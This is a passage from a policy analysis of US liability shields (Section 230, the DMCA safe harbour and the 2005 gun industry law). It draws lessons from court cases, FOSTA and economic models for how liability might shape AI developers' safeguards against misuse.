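Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to reverse the Prodigy ruling. The text in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* lists among its aims the removal of disincentives to develop and use filtering technology. It contains two protections:

- Subsection (c)(1) says that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provides.
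- Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that removes or restricts objectionable material, if it acts voluntarily and in good faith.

Only (c)(2) requires the company to do anything, so a platform that removes nothing can still rely on (c)(1). The statute also overrides, or preempts, inconsistent state law, which matters because most tort law is state law. It does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

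### Protection for platforms that knew

The courts soon had to decide whether (c)(1) also covered a platform that knew about the harm. In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, somebody posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless jokes about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" at the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisement. Zeran complained to AOL repeatedly, but new advertisements kept appearing. By the end of the month he was getting abusive calls about every two minutes, including death threats.

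Zeran argued that AOL was at least a distributor, like a newsstand, and became liable once he had told it about the posts. The federal appeals court disagreed in *Zeran v. America Online* (Wilkinson, 1997), treating distributor liability as a kind of publisher liability, which (c)(1) rules out. The court also predicted that if a complaint could create liability, platforms would delete any post someone complained about, true or false. They would also stop investigating on their own, because each investigation might give them the knowledge that made them liable.

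Both predictions are plausible, but Wilkinson had no evidence of how platforms behaved under a notice rule. His opinion also relied on the original poster remaining responsible, which was little help to Zeran because the poster was anonymous. Most other appeals courts followed the decision anyway. Brookings' *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230* argues that Wilkinson's reading overlooked ambiguities in the statute.

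The result was close to full immunity for harm done through users' posts, and courts usually applied it early in a case. A study by the law professor David Ardia, which the Congressional Research Service cites, looked at federal decisions up to September 2009. It found that almost all of the decisions upheld on appeal had been made before trial.

### What platforms spent anyway

The largest platforms built large moderation operations after *Zeran*, so liability was not their only reason to prevent misuse. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in January 2024 that Meta had about 40,000 people working on safety and security and had spent more than $20bn on it since 2016, including about $5bn in 2023. The $5bn was just under 4 percent of Meta's revenue that year, though safety and security covers more than moderation. Google said in December 2017 that it would have more than 10,000 people dealing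 with content that might break its rules.

Much of the pressure came from other businesses. Google made its promise after a year in which large advertisers left YouTube because their ads had appeared next to extremist videos. Apple removed the blogging service Tumblr from its App Store in November 2018 because of child sexual abuse material, and Tumblr announced a ban on adult content within weeks. Apple and Google removed the social network Parler from their app stores in January 2021, and Apple readmitted it only after it improved its moderation. Foreign law also added pressure. From 2018, Germany required large networks to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and networks without a proper system for handling complaints faced fines of up to €50m.

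ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argues that the shield itself encouraged companies to develop tools that let users control what they see. It also argues that immunity helped small companies enter the market by sparing them the risk of litigation costs over users' posts. The shield's effect on the development of user tools is hard to separate from the effect of pressure from advertisers and app stores. But (c)(2) did remove the penalty for moderating, and it is hard to imagine a company hiring thousands of moderators under the Prodigy rule.

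Safeguards that depend on this sort of pressure can disappear when it weakens or the owner stops caring about it. Twitter and Meta both cut safeguards while Section 230 stayed the same. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X, the company cut its trust and safety staff by about 30 percent, according to a January 2024 report by Australia's eSafety Commissioner. The number of engineers working on trust and safety fell from 279 to 55. Many advertisers left, but X did not restore its old staffing. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful content, and Zuckerberg acknowledged that the company would catch "less bad stuff".

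Effort also varied widely between companies under the same law. Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but does not require them to look for it. In 2023 Meta's services sent more than 30 million reports to the national clearinghouse, while Apple sent 267. Apple has no big social network, but a gap this large still suggests that the number of reports depends heavily on how hard a company chooses to look.

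### When immunity protected inaction

In October 2016, Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend began setting up fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr. The profiles said Herrick wanted violent sex and would pretend to resist. More than 1,000 men came to his home and workplace over the following months. Herrick and others complained to Grindr about 100 times and, according to his lawsuit, received only automatic replies. A rival app, Scruff, removed similar profiles and blocked the man who made them.

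Herrick sued Grindr for negligence and defective design because the app had no effective way to keep out an abusive user. A federal court dismissed most of the case in 2018. An appeals court upheld that decision in 2019, in *Herrick v. Grindr*, holding that the claims depended on information from another user. No court had to decide whether Grindr could have blocked the profiles at reasonable cost. If Herrick's account of what Scruff did is accurate, Grindr could have adopted the same cheap safeguard, and the immunity removed one reason to adopt it.

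Three women who had been trafficked as minors through advertisements on Backpage, a classified advertising site, alleged that the company had designed the site to help traffickers, for example by removing identifying data from photographs and accepting anonymous payments. In *Doe v. Backpage.com* (2016), a federal appeals court held that these design choices were a publisher's decisions, so Section 230 barred the claims. A Senate subcommittee reported in January 2017 that Backpage had deleted words suggesting that a girl was underage and then published the advertisements.

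Backpage earned its income from the advertisements, so refusing them would have cost it far more than the wages of some moderators. This makes it different from a company that neglects a safeguard to save money. The immunity mattered more for Backpage because no advertiser or app store had enough influence to change the business. Section 230 never covered federal crimes, so federal prosecutors could act throughout, but they did not seize the site until April 2018.

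### The 2018 exception

In response to Backpage, Congress narrowed Section 230's immunity through the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which became law on April 11, 2018. FOSTA allows victims to sue under the federal trafficking statute if the underlying conduct violates the federal ban on sex trafficking. It also allows some state prosecutions and makes it a federal crime to run an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Congress kept the protection for removing content in good faith, so it did not bring back the Prodigy rule.

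FOSTA is the closest thing to an experiment with Section 230, because it removed part of the shield for one kind of harm. Several companies responded by closing services. Craigslist shut its whole personals section two days after the Senate passed the bill, saying it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Most of the section's users were looking for a date and had nothing to do with trafficking. Reddit banned several forums where people discussed or advertised paid sex.

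This is the excessive caution that the economic model predicts when a company bears the cost of misuse but gains little from legitimate use. Craigslist charged nothing for most personal advertisements, so it lost little revenue by closing them, and checking every one for signs of trafficking would have been expensive. An AI developer might similarly respond to liability by refusing a whole category of requests, though it would be less willing to do so if customers paid well for that category.

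The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the effects in *Sex Trafficking: Online Platforms and Federal Prosecutions* (2021). By March 2021 prosecutors had charged the new crime once. They said they had succeeded with older laws, such as those on racketeering and money laundering. No victim had won damages under the new provision, and a court had dismissed the only claim the office found. The market had split among many sites. Some of the main ones were now based abroad, where American police found it harder to get evidence.

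The total number of online sex advertisements dropped sharply when Backpage closed but recovered much of the loss within months, according to an August 2018 *Washington Post* fact check by Glenn Kessler. That count includes all sex advertisements, and nobody has a reliable count of how many involved trafficking.

Researchers have also asked whether closing these sites made sex work more dangerous. In *Erased* (2020), Blunt and Wolf surveyed 98 sex workers who worked online. About 72 percent reported more economic instability after FOSTA and Backpage's closure, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The survey had no comparison group, and the organisation that ran it, Hacking//Hustling, opposed the law.

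Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp used a stronger design in *Craigslist's Effect on Violence Against Women* (2019). Craigslist opened its erotic services section in different cities at different times between 2002 and 2010, so they could compare cities that had the section with cities that did not yet have it. They estimated that it reduced the female homicide rate by 10 to 17 percent, perhaps because sex workers could check clients online and work indoors. The size of the estimate is a reason to doubt it, because sex workers are only a small share of female homicide victims. The study also measured the effects of opening a site, years before FOSTA, so it is only indirect evidence about the effects of closing one.

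Studies of FOSTA also can't easily separate the effect of the change in liability from the loss of Backpage, the largest site, which prosecutors seized under older laws five days before the president signed the bill. The law introduced the threat of prison together with the threat of damages, so the effect of damages alone is hard to isolate. Craigslist's closure of its personals section is better evidence, because it came before the seizure and the company gave the bill as its reason.

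Later court decisions limited the civil exception. In *Does v. Reddit* (2022), a federal appeals court held that victims can use it only if the website's own conduct broke the criminal trafficking law, which generally requires the site to have knowingly taken part in trafficking. A site that carelessly failed to notice traffickers is therefore still immune, so it has little reason to look harder for them and may have a reason to look less.

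### What economic models predict

*Holding Platforms Liable* (2021), by Xinyu Hua and Kathryn Spier, analyses a platform that charges both safe and harmful firms to interact with its users. If the harmful firms must pay for all the damage they do, and can afford to, they stay away and the platform needs no liability of its own. But if they are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay the damages they owe, they join and the platform makes money from them. Making the platform liable may then lead it to raise its price, which drives out harmful firms, and to spend money on finding and removing them.

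In the model, the best level of platform liability may be less than the full harm, depending partly on whether the victims are the platform's customers or bystanders. AI misuse mostly harms bystanders, and the criminals usually can't pay, so the model's case for liability applies fairly well to developers that run their own AI systems, though less well if they can't tell harmful users from safe ones.

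*Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2021) examines the side effects of holding platforms liable. It models a platform that carries both original products and products that infringe intellectual property. Liability makes the platform remove more of the infringing products, which protects innovators from cheap competition and encourages them to invest. But buyers then have less choice and face higher prices, and some leave. If enough of them leave, innovators lose more in sales than they gain from the protection, and innovation falls. Liability therefore works best when innovators respond strongly to the change and buyers don't. The model doesn't cover violence or fraud, but the risk of losing legitimate users also applies to safeguards against those.

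### Suits over design

Since 2021 claimants have had more success suing over a platform's design than over its users' posts. Snapchat once had a filter that displayed how fast a user was moving. In 2017 three young men died in a Wisconsin car crash after reaching 123 miles per hour, and one of them had opened the filter shortly before. Their parents alleged that Snap knew users believed the app would reward them for exceeding 100 miles per hour. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 did not apply because the parents were suing Snap as the maker of a dangerous product, and their claim did not depend on anything a user had published. Snap removed the filter about six weeks after the ruling.

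The same argument then worked in a case of deliberate misuse. Omegle, which paired strangers at random for video chats, matched an 11-year-old girl with a man who went on to abuse her sexually for years. In 2022 a federal judge in Oregon let her sue, because Omegle would not have needed to review anyone's messages to avoid pairing children with adults. Herrick had lost with a similar argument three years earlier. Omegle closed in November 2023 as part of a settlement.

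The changes at Snap and Omegle are better evidence about the effects of liability than most of the changes AI developers have made, because each company acted soon after losing its immunity in a particular case. But Snap dropped a feature that it said few people used, and Omegle shut down, so neither response was a finely adjusted safeguard.

The largest design cases accuse social media companies of addicting children. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. A New Mexico jury had ruled against Meta the day before, Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. The Los Angeles jury awarded only $6m, and the judge later refused to overturn the award, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta has appealed, according to Associated Press' *Meta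 appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

The cases still to come involved much more money. On August 10 the Ninth Circuit let about 2,400 suits continue without deciding whether Section 230 covers them (Stanciuc 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). The court said that Section 230 gives a company a defence against liability but no right to avoid a lawsuit, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. A platform that loses on Section 230 at the start of a case must therefore usually wait until the end to appeal.

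Sixteen days later Meta agreed to pay $17bn, about 8 percent of its 2025 revenue, to settle the claims of 47 states. It also agreed to a daily time limit for children, no notifications during school hours, stronger age checks and better parental controls (Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The settlement shows that legal exposure can force a company to adopt specific safeguards after years of bad publicity have failed to. It is not purely a product of tort law, though, because the states had sued in 2023 under consumer protection and children's privacy laws as well as over design.

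Critics think the courts are going too far. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that claimants have relabelled editorial decisions about users' posts as design defects, and that experts reject the theory of addiction behind the verdicts. The first objection has some merit, because a feed's addictiveness probably depends on the posts it shows. It applies less well to Lemmon's claim, since the filter could encourage speeding even if the user never sent the picture.

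### Proposals to attach conditions

In *The Internet Will Not Break* (2017), Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes proposed making the shield conditional. Under their amendment, (c)(1) would protect only a service that "takes reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses". Grindr would have had to defend its response to Herrick's complaints, and Backpage would almost certainly have lost its protection.

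Immunity conditioned on reasonable care would still add protection, even though a reasonable company already wins a negligence case. If courts judged the whole system, the immunity would help a platform whose system was good overall but missed a particular post. It would also protect that platform from defamation claims that don't require carelessness. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be protection when one user gets past generally sound safeguards.

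The main reply is that such a condition destroys much of the shield's value. A judge can often see from the complaint that a user wrote the offending post and dismiss the case immediately. But to decide whether the platform took reasonable steps, the judge needs its internal records and expert testimony, so the case may last for years. Law professor Eric Goldman made this argument in *Why Section 230 Is Better Than the First Amendment* (2019). Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) also describes early dismissal as the statute's true benefit. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that long lawsuits burden small services as well as large ones.

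That cost is also part of what makes liability work, because a company that can end every case in its first month has no reason to worry about what its internal records would show. A clearer condition could reduce the expense. Citron's *How to Fix Section 230* (2023) narrows the proposal, focusing on intimate privacy violations, stalking and harassment and setting out more specific duties.

Official proposals have mostly used other methods. A draft from Senator Warner's office would remove the shield for speech that a platform was paid to make available, and would require the platform to prove that it qualified for the shield. The Department of Justice's *Ramseyer Draft Legislative Reforms to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* would stop platforms from using (c)(1) to defend removing posts, leaving them with the good-faith protection in (c)(2). Other bills target recommendation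 algorithms, and Holmes (2023) notes in *Liability for Algorithmic Recommendations* that such changes might violate the First Amendment. In February 2026 Senator Dick Durbin held an event calling for Section 230 to expire, according to Techdirt's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Goes To Washington DC, Gets Section 230 Completely Backwards* (2026).

On March 18, 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing for the statute's thirtieth anniversary. *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (Carson, 2026) describes two common criticisms of the statute. One is that Congress needed only (c)(2) and could have let the courts decide liability for other people's content. The other is that *Zeran* protected platforms even when they knew about the harm. Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, concluded that Congress should not give a young industry broad immunity, because the industry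 will be powerful enough to defend that immunity by the time the damage is clear. The first significant exception for victims, FOSTA, took 22 years, which supports his point about delay.

Carson had earlier claimed that Section 230 "dulled the incentive to design for child well-being" (Carson (2025), in *A New Section 230*). The settlement with the states is consistent with that, but he gives no comparison with platforms that lacked this immunity. Since 2000, European law has protected hosts only until they learn of illegal content, which is close to the rule Zeran wanted, yet European children used much the same Instagram. The comparison with Europe is imperfect because an addictive feed is not illegal content.

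### Is a developer like a host?

Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, say it is generally accepted that Section 230 does not cover generative AI, though no court has settled the matter. For a new statute, it is more useful to ask whether the reasons for protecting hosts also apply to AI developers.

Wilkinson's main reason was that AOL could not read millions of messages that other people had written. A developer's model processes every request and produces every answer, so refusal training can affect each answer before anybody sees it. The developer still cannot detect all misuse, because a swindler's letter can look like a real bank's, but it has far more control over the output than AOL had over an advertisement for T-shirts. Carson made a similar distinction in his testimony, and accepted that a platform might keep its protection when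 it only hosts material that users made with AI. On that view, X could have a defence for a fake image that a user uploaded, but xAI would have none for an image that Grok made.

The Prodigy problem applies better to AI developers. A developer that monitors its users learns things that claimants can use against it, as OpenAI did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. This is an argument for a provision like (c)(2), which would protect a developer that closes an account or reports a user in good faith. It is a much weaker argument for one like (c)(1), which would protect a developer whether or not it monitored its users.

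Developers may also feel less of the outside pressure that made platforms moderate. Advertisers left YouTube because anyone could see which videos their ads appeared beside, but conversations with a chatbot are usually private. Grok's images caused a scandal within days largely because Grok posted them publicly. Once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer is no longer a host, and an app store that objects to the model's misuse may have nothing to remove.

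## The copyright safe harbour: platforms shielded on conditions

Section 230 does not cover intellectual property, so platforms needed separate protection from liability for pirated films and songs. Congress granted them conditional immunity in Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Many companies are protected by both laws, so Section 512 offers a long record of how technology companies behave when their immunity is conditional.

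### The conditions

Section 512 has separate safe harbours for internet access, temporary storage, hosting and linking. The law professor Tyler Ochoa, in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, sets out the conditions. A host such as YouTube must:

- remove infringing material "expeditiously" when the copyright owner sends a proper notice;
- remove it just as quickly if the host learns of it in another way, or knows of facts that make the infringement obvious;
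- earn nothing directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control;
- adopt and "reasonably implement" a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances.

Companies that sell internet access have nothing to take down, but they too need a policy on repeat infringers.

The statute does not require anyone to look for piracy. Courts have also held that only knowledge of specific infringing material counts against a host, so it doesn't lose its protection merely because its managers know that the site contains a lot of piracy. A host that does look and finds a pirated film stays protected if it removes the film promptly. That partly solves the Prodigy problem.

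A platform outside the safe harbour could face large damages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a claimant who wins can choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 1,000 songs, damages could range from $750,000 to $150m.

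### Millions of notices and many mistakes

Copyright owners came to use the system heavily. A research review by CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, cites an early study that found only 734 notices to Google over several years from March 2002. Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)* records that Google's search engine received 108 million takedown requests in six months of 2013, most of them sent by software.

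For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield interviewed platforms and copyright owners and examined a sample of about 1,800 of those requests. They judged nearly 30 percent to be of questionable validity. Some failed to identify the material properly, and others targeted uses that copyright law might permit. In about 4 percent, the page did not match the work the sender claimed to own. If the sample is representative, senders made more than four million of these plainly mistaken requests in half a year.

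Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* disputes how far these figures can be generalised, because the notices came from a public database and most had been sent to Google. The objection is fair, since notices to a search engine concern links, and notices to hosts may have a different error rate. The requests classed as "questionable" were also not necessarily wrong, and the study counted requests, so it doesn't show how much lawful material disappeared.

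The copyright safe harbour gives platforms a good reason to remove material when they are unsure whether it infringes. A platform that complies with a mistaken notice loses one video and is largely protected from a suit by the person who uploaded it. If it rejects a valid notice, it risks losing its protection and paying up to $150,000 in damages. Users can send a counter-notice to have their material restored, but platforms told researchers that few did. An AI developer that can be sued faces the same imbalance when it decides whether to refuse a request.

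The notice system also depends on victims being able to find the harm. Record companies hire firms to search for their songs, and each notice identifies exactly what the platform should remove. A woman who finds a sexualised image of herself on X could send a similar notice about Grok, but a pensioner who receives a swindler's letter could not send one without knowing which model wrote it. A notice condition for AI developers would therefore encourage them to respond to visible misuse, but would do little about most fraud.

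### Why YouTube built Content ID

Most platforms in the study handled notices by hand and did little more than the law required. A few went further and filtered uploads, which the researchers call "DMCA Plus". The best-known filter is YouTube's Content ID, which launched in October 2007. Copyright owners supply copies of their works, and the software compares every new upload with them. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, track its audience or take the advertising revenue. Google says it has invested more than $100m in the system.

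Section 512 did not require YouTube to build Content ID, but the threat of liability probably contributed. The media company Viacom sued YouTube for more than $1bn in March 2007, seven months before the filter launched. Nobody knew then whether YouTube qualified for the safe harbour, and the second court ruling that it did came only in 2013. Viacom did not seek damages for the period after Content ID was working, so the filter seems to have limited YouTube's exposure to damages.

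YouTube also had commercial reasons to build a system for identifying music. In September 2006, before Viacom sued, it promised one as part of a licensing deal with Warner Music. YouTube wanted licensed songs and the record companies wanted to be paid for them, so the system was useful to both. Owners now choose to take the revenue on about 90 percent of Content ID claims, so the video stays up and YouTube keeps its share. But the labels could also threaten to sue in 2006, and Universal Music's chief executive publicly accused YouTube of infringement that September. The licensing deals were partly a way of settling potential lawsuits, so YouTube's commercial and legal motives can't be cleanly separated.

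Safeguards against AI misuse seldom pay for themselves as Content ID does, which can earn money for everyone involved when it matches a song. A developer earns nothing by blocking a request for help with fraud, and fraud victims have no music to offer it in return for better monitoring. Content ID shows that a company may go well beyond the legal minimum when it faces uncertain liability and can also profit from the safeguard. It is weaker evidence that liability alone would have produced the same investment.

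Content ID makes mistakes too. YouTube reported about 722 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1 percent of them but won about 60 percent of those disputes, or some 2.2 million. The true number of errors is probably higher, because many people don't dispute mistaken claims. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Landmark study on the effects of copyright takedown abuse* (2016), Urban and her co-authors recommend that measures like Content ID "remain entirely voluntary". They worry about errors and about the cost to small platforms, few of which could spend $100m on a filter.

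### How Cox lost its protection

Cox Communications, a large American internet provider, had a policy on repeat infringers but barely enforced it. In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record labels sent Cox more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music illegally. The policy allowed a subscriber 13 strikes, beginning with polite requests to stop, before facing termination. In those two years, Ochoa reports, Cox closed 32 accounts for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

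In the first lawsuit, brought by the music company BMG, a federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, held in 2018 that Cox had not reasonably implemented its policy and so had no safe harbour. Internal emails showed that employees routinely reinstated known infringers to keep their subscription fees, according to Mass Law Blog's *Why Bother With the DMCA?* (2026). Without those emails, the policy might have looked adequate. A company can therefore easily evade a condition that it can satisfy with a written document, unless somebody can inspect what its staff do.

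Sony and the other labels sued later in 2018 over the same period, and Cox had to defend itself without the safe harbour. In December 2019 a jury found that it had wilfully contributed to the infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1bn, or almost $100,000 per work. The award would have been about $7.5m at the statutory minimum. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit rejected one of the labels' two legal theories, which required direct profit from the piracy, because Cox had made none, and it ordered a new trial on damages. It upheld the other theory, contributory infringement, because Cox had kept serving people it knew to be infringing.

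### The Supreme Court removes the threat

On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment against Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A claimant can prove intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that its service was "tailored" to infringement, with no other substantial use. Cox had not encouraged infringement, and its internet service has many lawful uses. Cox was not liable merely because it continued to serve particular customers it knew were infringing.

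The Court also gave Cox credit for having "repeatedly discouraged" infringement through warnings, suspensions and terminations, the same measures that the Fourth Circuit had found too weak for the safe harbour. The Court's test concerned intent, so weak safeguards were enough to show that Cox was not promoting piracy. An AI developer judged by a similar test would need some safeguards, but would gain little legal advantage from making them effective.

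Sony argued that this reading would leave the safe harbour with no purpose, because nobody needs protection from liability that doesn't exist. Thomas replied that Section 512 only creates defences. Under the statute, a company's failure to qualify must not count against its argument that it did nothing wrong. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the majority's reasoning. She wrote that it "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence", since internet providers now face no realistic risk of liability whatever they know about their users. According to Mass Law Blog, Cox's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the safe harbour would no longer "do anything at all" under Cox's preferred rule.

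Copyright owners soon abandoned most of their other cases. Van der Sar reported in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* that the labels dropped suits against Verizon and Altice within weeks. The internet provider RCN says every other case of this kind against an American provider is now effectively over, and has asked a court to dismiss the case against it.

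Mass Law Blog argues that platforms that host material can now ignore takedown notices too, but Ochoa thinks most will keep complying. The safe harbour also protects hosts from claims that they copied the material themselves or profited from infringement they could control, and those claims don't require intent. Ochoa's view is more convincing for a site that sells advertising beside pirated videos, because its income may depend on those videos. A judge in Seattle has also refused to cancel a $42m judgment because of the Cox ruling. The judgment was against a Ukrainian host that had once advertised "DMCA Ignored" services, according to Van der Sar, in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment*.

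### Conditions need liability behind them

A company will meet the conditions of a safe harbour only if doing so costs less than the liability it avoids. Suppose, for illustration, that enforcing the policy properly would have cost Cox $20m in lost subscriptions over the two years. Enforcement would then have been worthwhile if it avoided a more than 2 percent chance of a $1bn award. Cox may have thought the chance was lower, since copyright owners had rarely sued access providers before. After the Supreme Court's ruling, the chance is close to zero for an ordinary access provider, and even a policy costing $1m is hard to justify on legal grounds alone.

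The same reasoning applies to the invented developer in the first section, which accepted an audited safe harbour at a cost of $55m because it expected to pay $80m without one. If courts then ruled that developers owe nothing for misuse, the developer would be protected without the safe harbour and could switch to the weaker package A for $30m. Its safeguards would then get worse even though the safe harbour was still law.

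This could happen to AI developers, because their liability for misuse is unsettled. If courts accept OpenAI's argument that it had no duty to warn in the Tumbler Ridge cases, developers would gain little from a safe harbour against failure-to-warn claims and would have little reason to meet its conditions. Until the courts rule, the uncertainty may make protection attractive, as it probably did for YouTube in 2007. Lawmakers therefore can't assume that developers who accept conditions now will still have a reason to meet them in ten years.

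*Cox* does not decide those cases, because it interprets the Copyright Act and most misuse suits rely on state negligence law, which doesn't usually require intent. The Congressional Research Service does expect the ruling to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' copyright infringement. Ochoa criticises the Court for treating a service like a product. The maker of a video recorder has no further contact with the buyer, but an internet provider can cut off a customer it knows to be infringing. A developer that runs its own model is like the internet provider, while one that releases an open-weight model is more like the maker of the recorder.

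The Congressional Research Service mentions two ways Congress could restore the force of Section 512. It could define liability for contributory infringement in the Copyright Act, or make some of the safe harbour's requirements mandatory. An equivalent AI statute would create a duty to take reasonable care against misuse and protect developers who meet specific standards. A developer that ignored the standards would then face a claim under the statute, even if courts had decided that victims had no claim under ordinary negligence law.

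## The 2005 gun industry law: manufacturers shielded from suits over criminal misuse

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 is a closer legal match for AI developers than Section 230 or the copyright safe harbour, which protect companies that carry other people's material. AI developers make the product themselves, as gun makers do. The Act shields gun makers from suits when a criminal misuses a gun that works as they intended. Congress passed it to end a wave of lawsuits meant to change how the industry designed and sold guns.

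### The suits of the 1990s

Courts had rejected most earlier suits over shootings. Sonner's *A Crack in the Floodgates* describes "a wealth of judicial precedent" protecting the industry when third parties used guns criminally. Claimants in the 1990s therefore focused on how makers sold their guns. In *Hamilton v. Beretta*, relatives of people shot dead in New York argued that makers oversupplied shops in states with weak gun laws, and that traffickers then brought the guns north. They saw control over distribution as the missing safeguard. In 1999 a federal jury in Brooklyn found 15 makers negligent and awarded damages against three.

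New York's highest court rejected the theory in 2001, holding that the gun makers owed the victims no duty because too many other people came between the manufacturer and the shooter. But it suggested that a maker might owe a duty if it had reason to know that a particular distributor was supplying traffickers.

Cities had meanwhile begun suing to recover the costs of gun violence. New Orleans sued in October 1998 over guns without locks or other safety mechanisms. Chicago followed two weeks later with a suit over sales practices, and about 30 cities and counties sued within a year. FindLaw's *City Lawsuits Against Gun Industry Will Pressure Firearm Manufacturers* describes the suits as seeking both safer designs and sales practices that kept guns away from people who could not legally own them.

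Gun makers had some of the information they needed to control sales. When police recover a gun at a crime scene, the federal firearms agency, ATF, can trace its serial number to the shop that sold it. The federal housing department (HUD, 2000) estimated that 1.2 percent of dealers sold 57 percent of the guns used in crimes. A maker could cut off those dealers without knowing anything about individual buyers. According to a law review note by Kravitz, a federal judge found in *NAACP v. AcuSport* (2003) that makers and distributors could use trace data to "substantially reduce" the number of guns reaching the illegal market. The judge dismissed the case on other grounds.

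### Smith & Wesson's agreement

Smith & Wesson, then the largest American gun maker, was facing more than 30 suits by early 2000. The Clinton administration was also threatening to support a suit on behalf of the country's 3,200 public housing authorities. On March 17 the company signed an agreement with the federal government, two state attorneys general and a group of cities, which promised to drop their suits.

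According to HUD's summary, *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury*, the company promised locks on every gun, a hidden second serial number and indicators showing whether a pistol was loaded. It would spend 2 percent of its firearms revenue on "smart" guns, which only an authorised user can fire, and build that technology into all new models within three years. It would sell only through dealers who accepted a code of conduct, and act against any dealer linked to a disproportionate number of crime guns. A five-member commission, with one member chosen by the manufacturers, would check compliance.

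Smith & Wesson was already supplying trigger locks with its handguns and working on smart guns before the agreement, according to the Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker*. But the supervision of dealers went well beyond ordinary practice, and the company accepted it to end lawsuits. This is fairly direct evidence that the threat of liability can persuade a manufacturer to promise safeguards against misuse.

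Gun owners responded with a boycott. The National Rifle Association called the deal "a futile act of craven self-interest" (NRA, 2000). A Smith & Wesson spokesman said sales had roughly halved, according to the Associated Press' *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet* (2001), while HuffPost's *Smith & Wesson Broke Clinton-Era Gun Safety Pledge To Boost Profits* puts the fall at 40 percent. ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry* reported that handgun sales were falling across the industry, so the boycott was not the only cause. In May 2001 the company's British owner sold it for $15m, a fraction of what it had paid.

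No other maker joined. Glock had taken part in the talks but left before the signing, partly because its negotiator doubted that smart guns would work. According to a statement published by the NRA (2000), Beretta objected to the requirement that dealers carry $1m of liability insurance because it expected the insurance to attract more lawsuits.

Andrew Cuomo, who led the negotiations as housing secretary, gives another reason in a memoir quoted in Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*. He writes that the other makers expected George W. Bush to win the presidency and give them immunity, so they decided to wait. If Cuomo is right, the prospect of immunity discouraged safeguards five years before the Act passed. But he had an obvious interest in blaming the election, and the makers could also see the boycott hurting Smith & Wesson.

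The agreement was supposed to be enforceable as a court order and a contract, but the Bush administration did not enforce it. Smith & Wesson later introduced high-capacity pistols and its first assault-style rifle, and by 2010 it was selling more than 100,000 such rifles a year, HuffPost reported.

### What the Act bars

President Bush signed the Act on October 26, 2005. It bars suits against makers and sellers of guns and ammunition, and their trade associations, over harm "resulting from the criminal or unlawful misuse" of their products. The bar applies to cities as well as victims, whether they seek damages or court orders. The Act also required courts to dismiss pending suits of this kind immediately. Its text is in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms* (2022).

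A maker does not have to adopt any safeguard to qualify, although it must hold a federal licence. The main exceptions for victims are:

- **Knowing violations of sales law.** A victim can sue if the company knowingly broke a state or federal statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count.
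- **Negligent entrustment.** A victim can sue a seller that supplied a gun to somebody it knew, or should have known, was likely to use it dangerously.
- **Defects.** A victim can sue over death, injury or property damage caused by a fault in design or manufacture when somebody used the gun as intended or in a foreseeable way.

There are also exceptions for breach of warranty and for certain criminal convictions of the person who transferred the gun.

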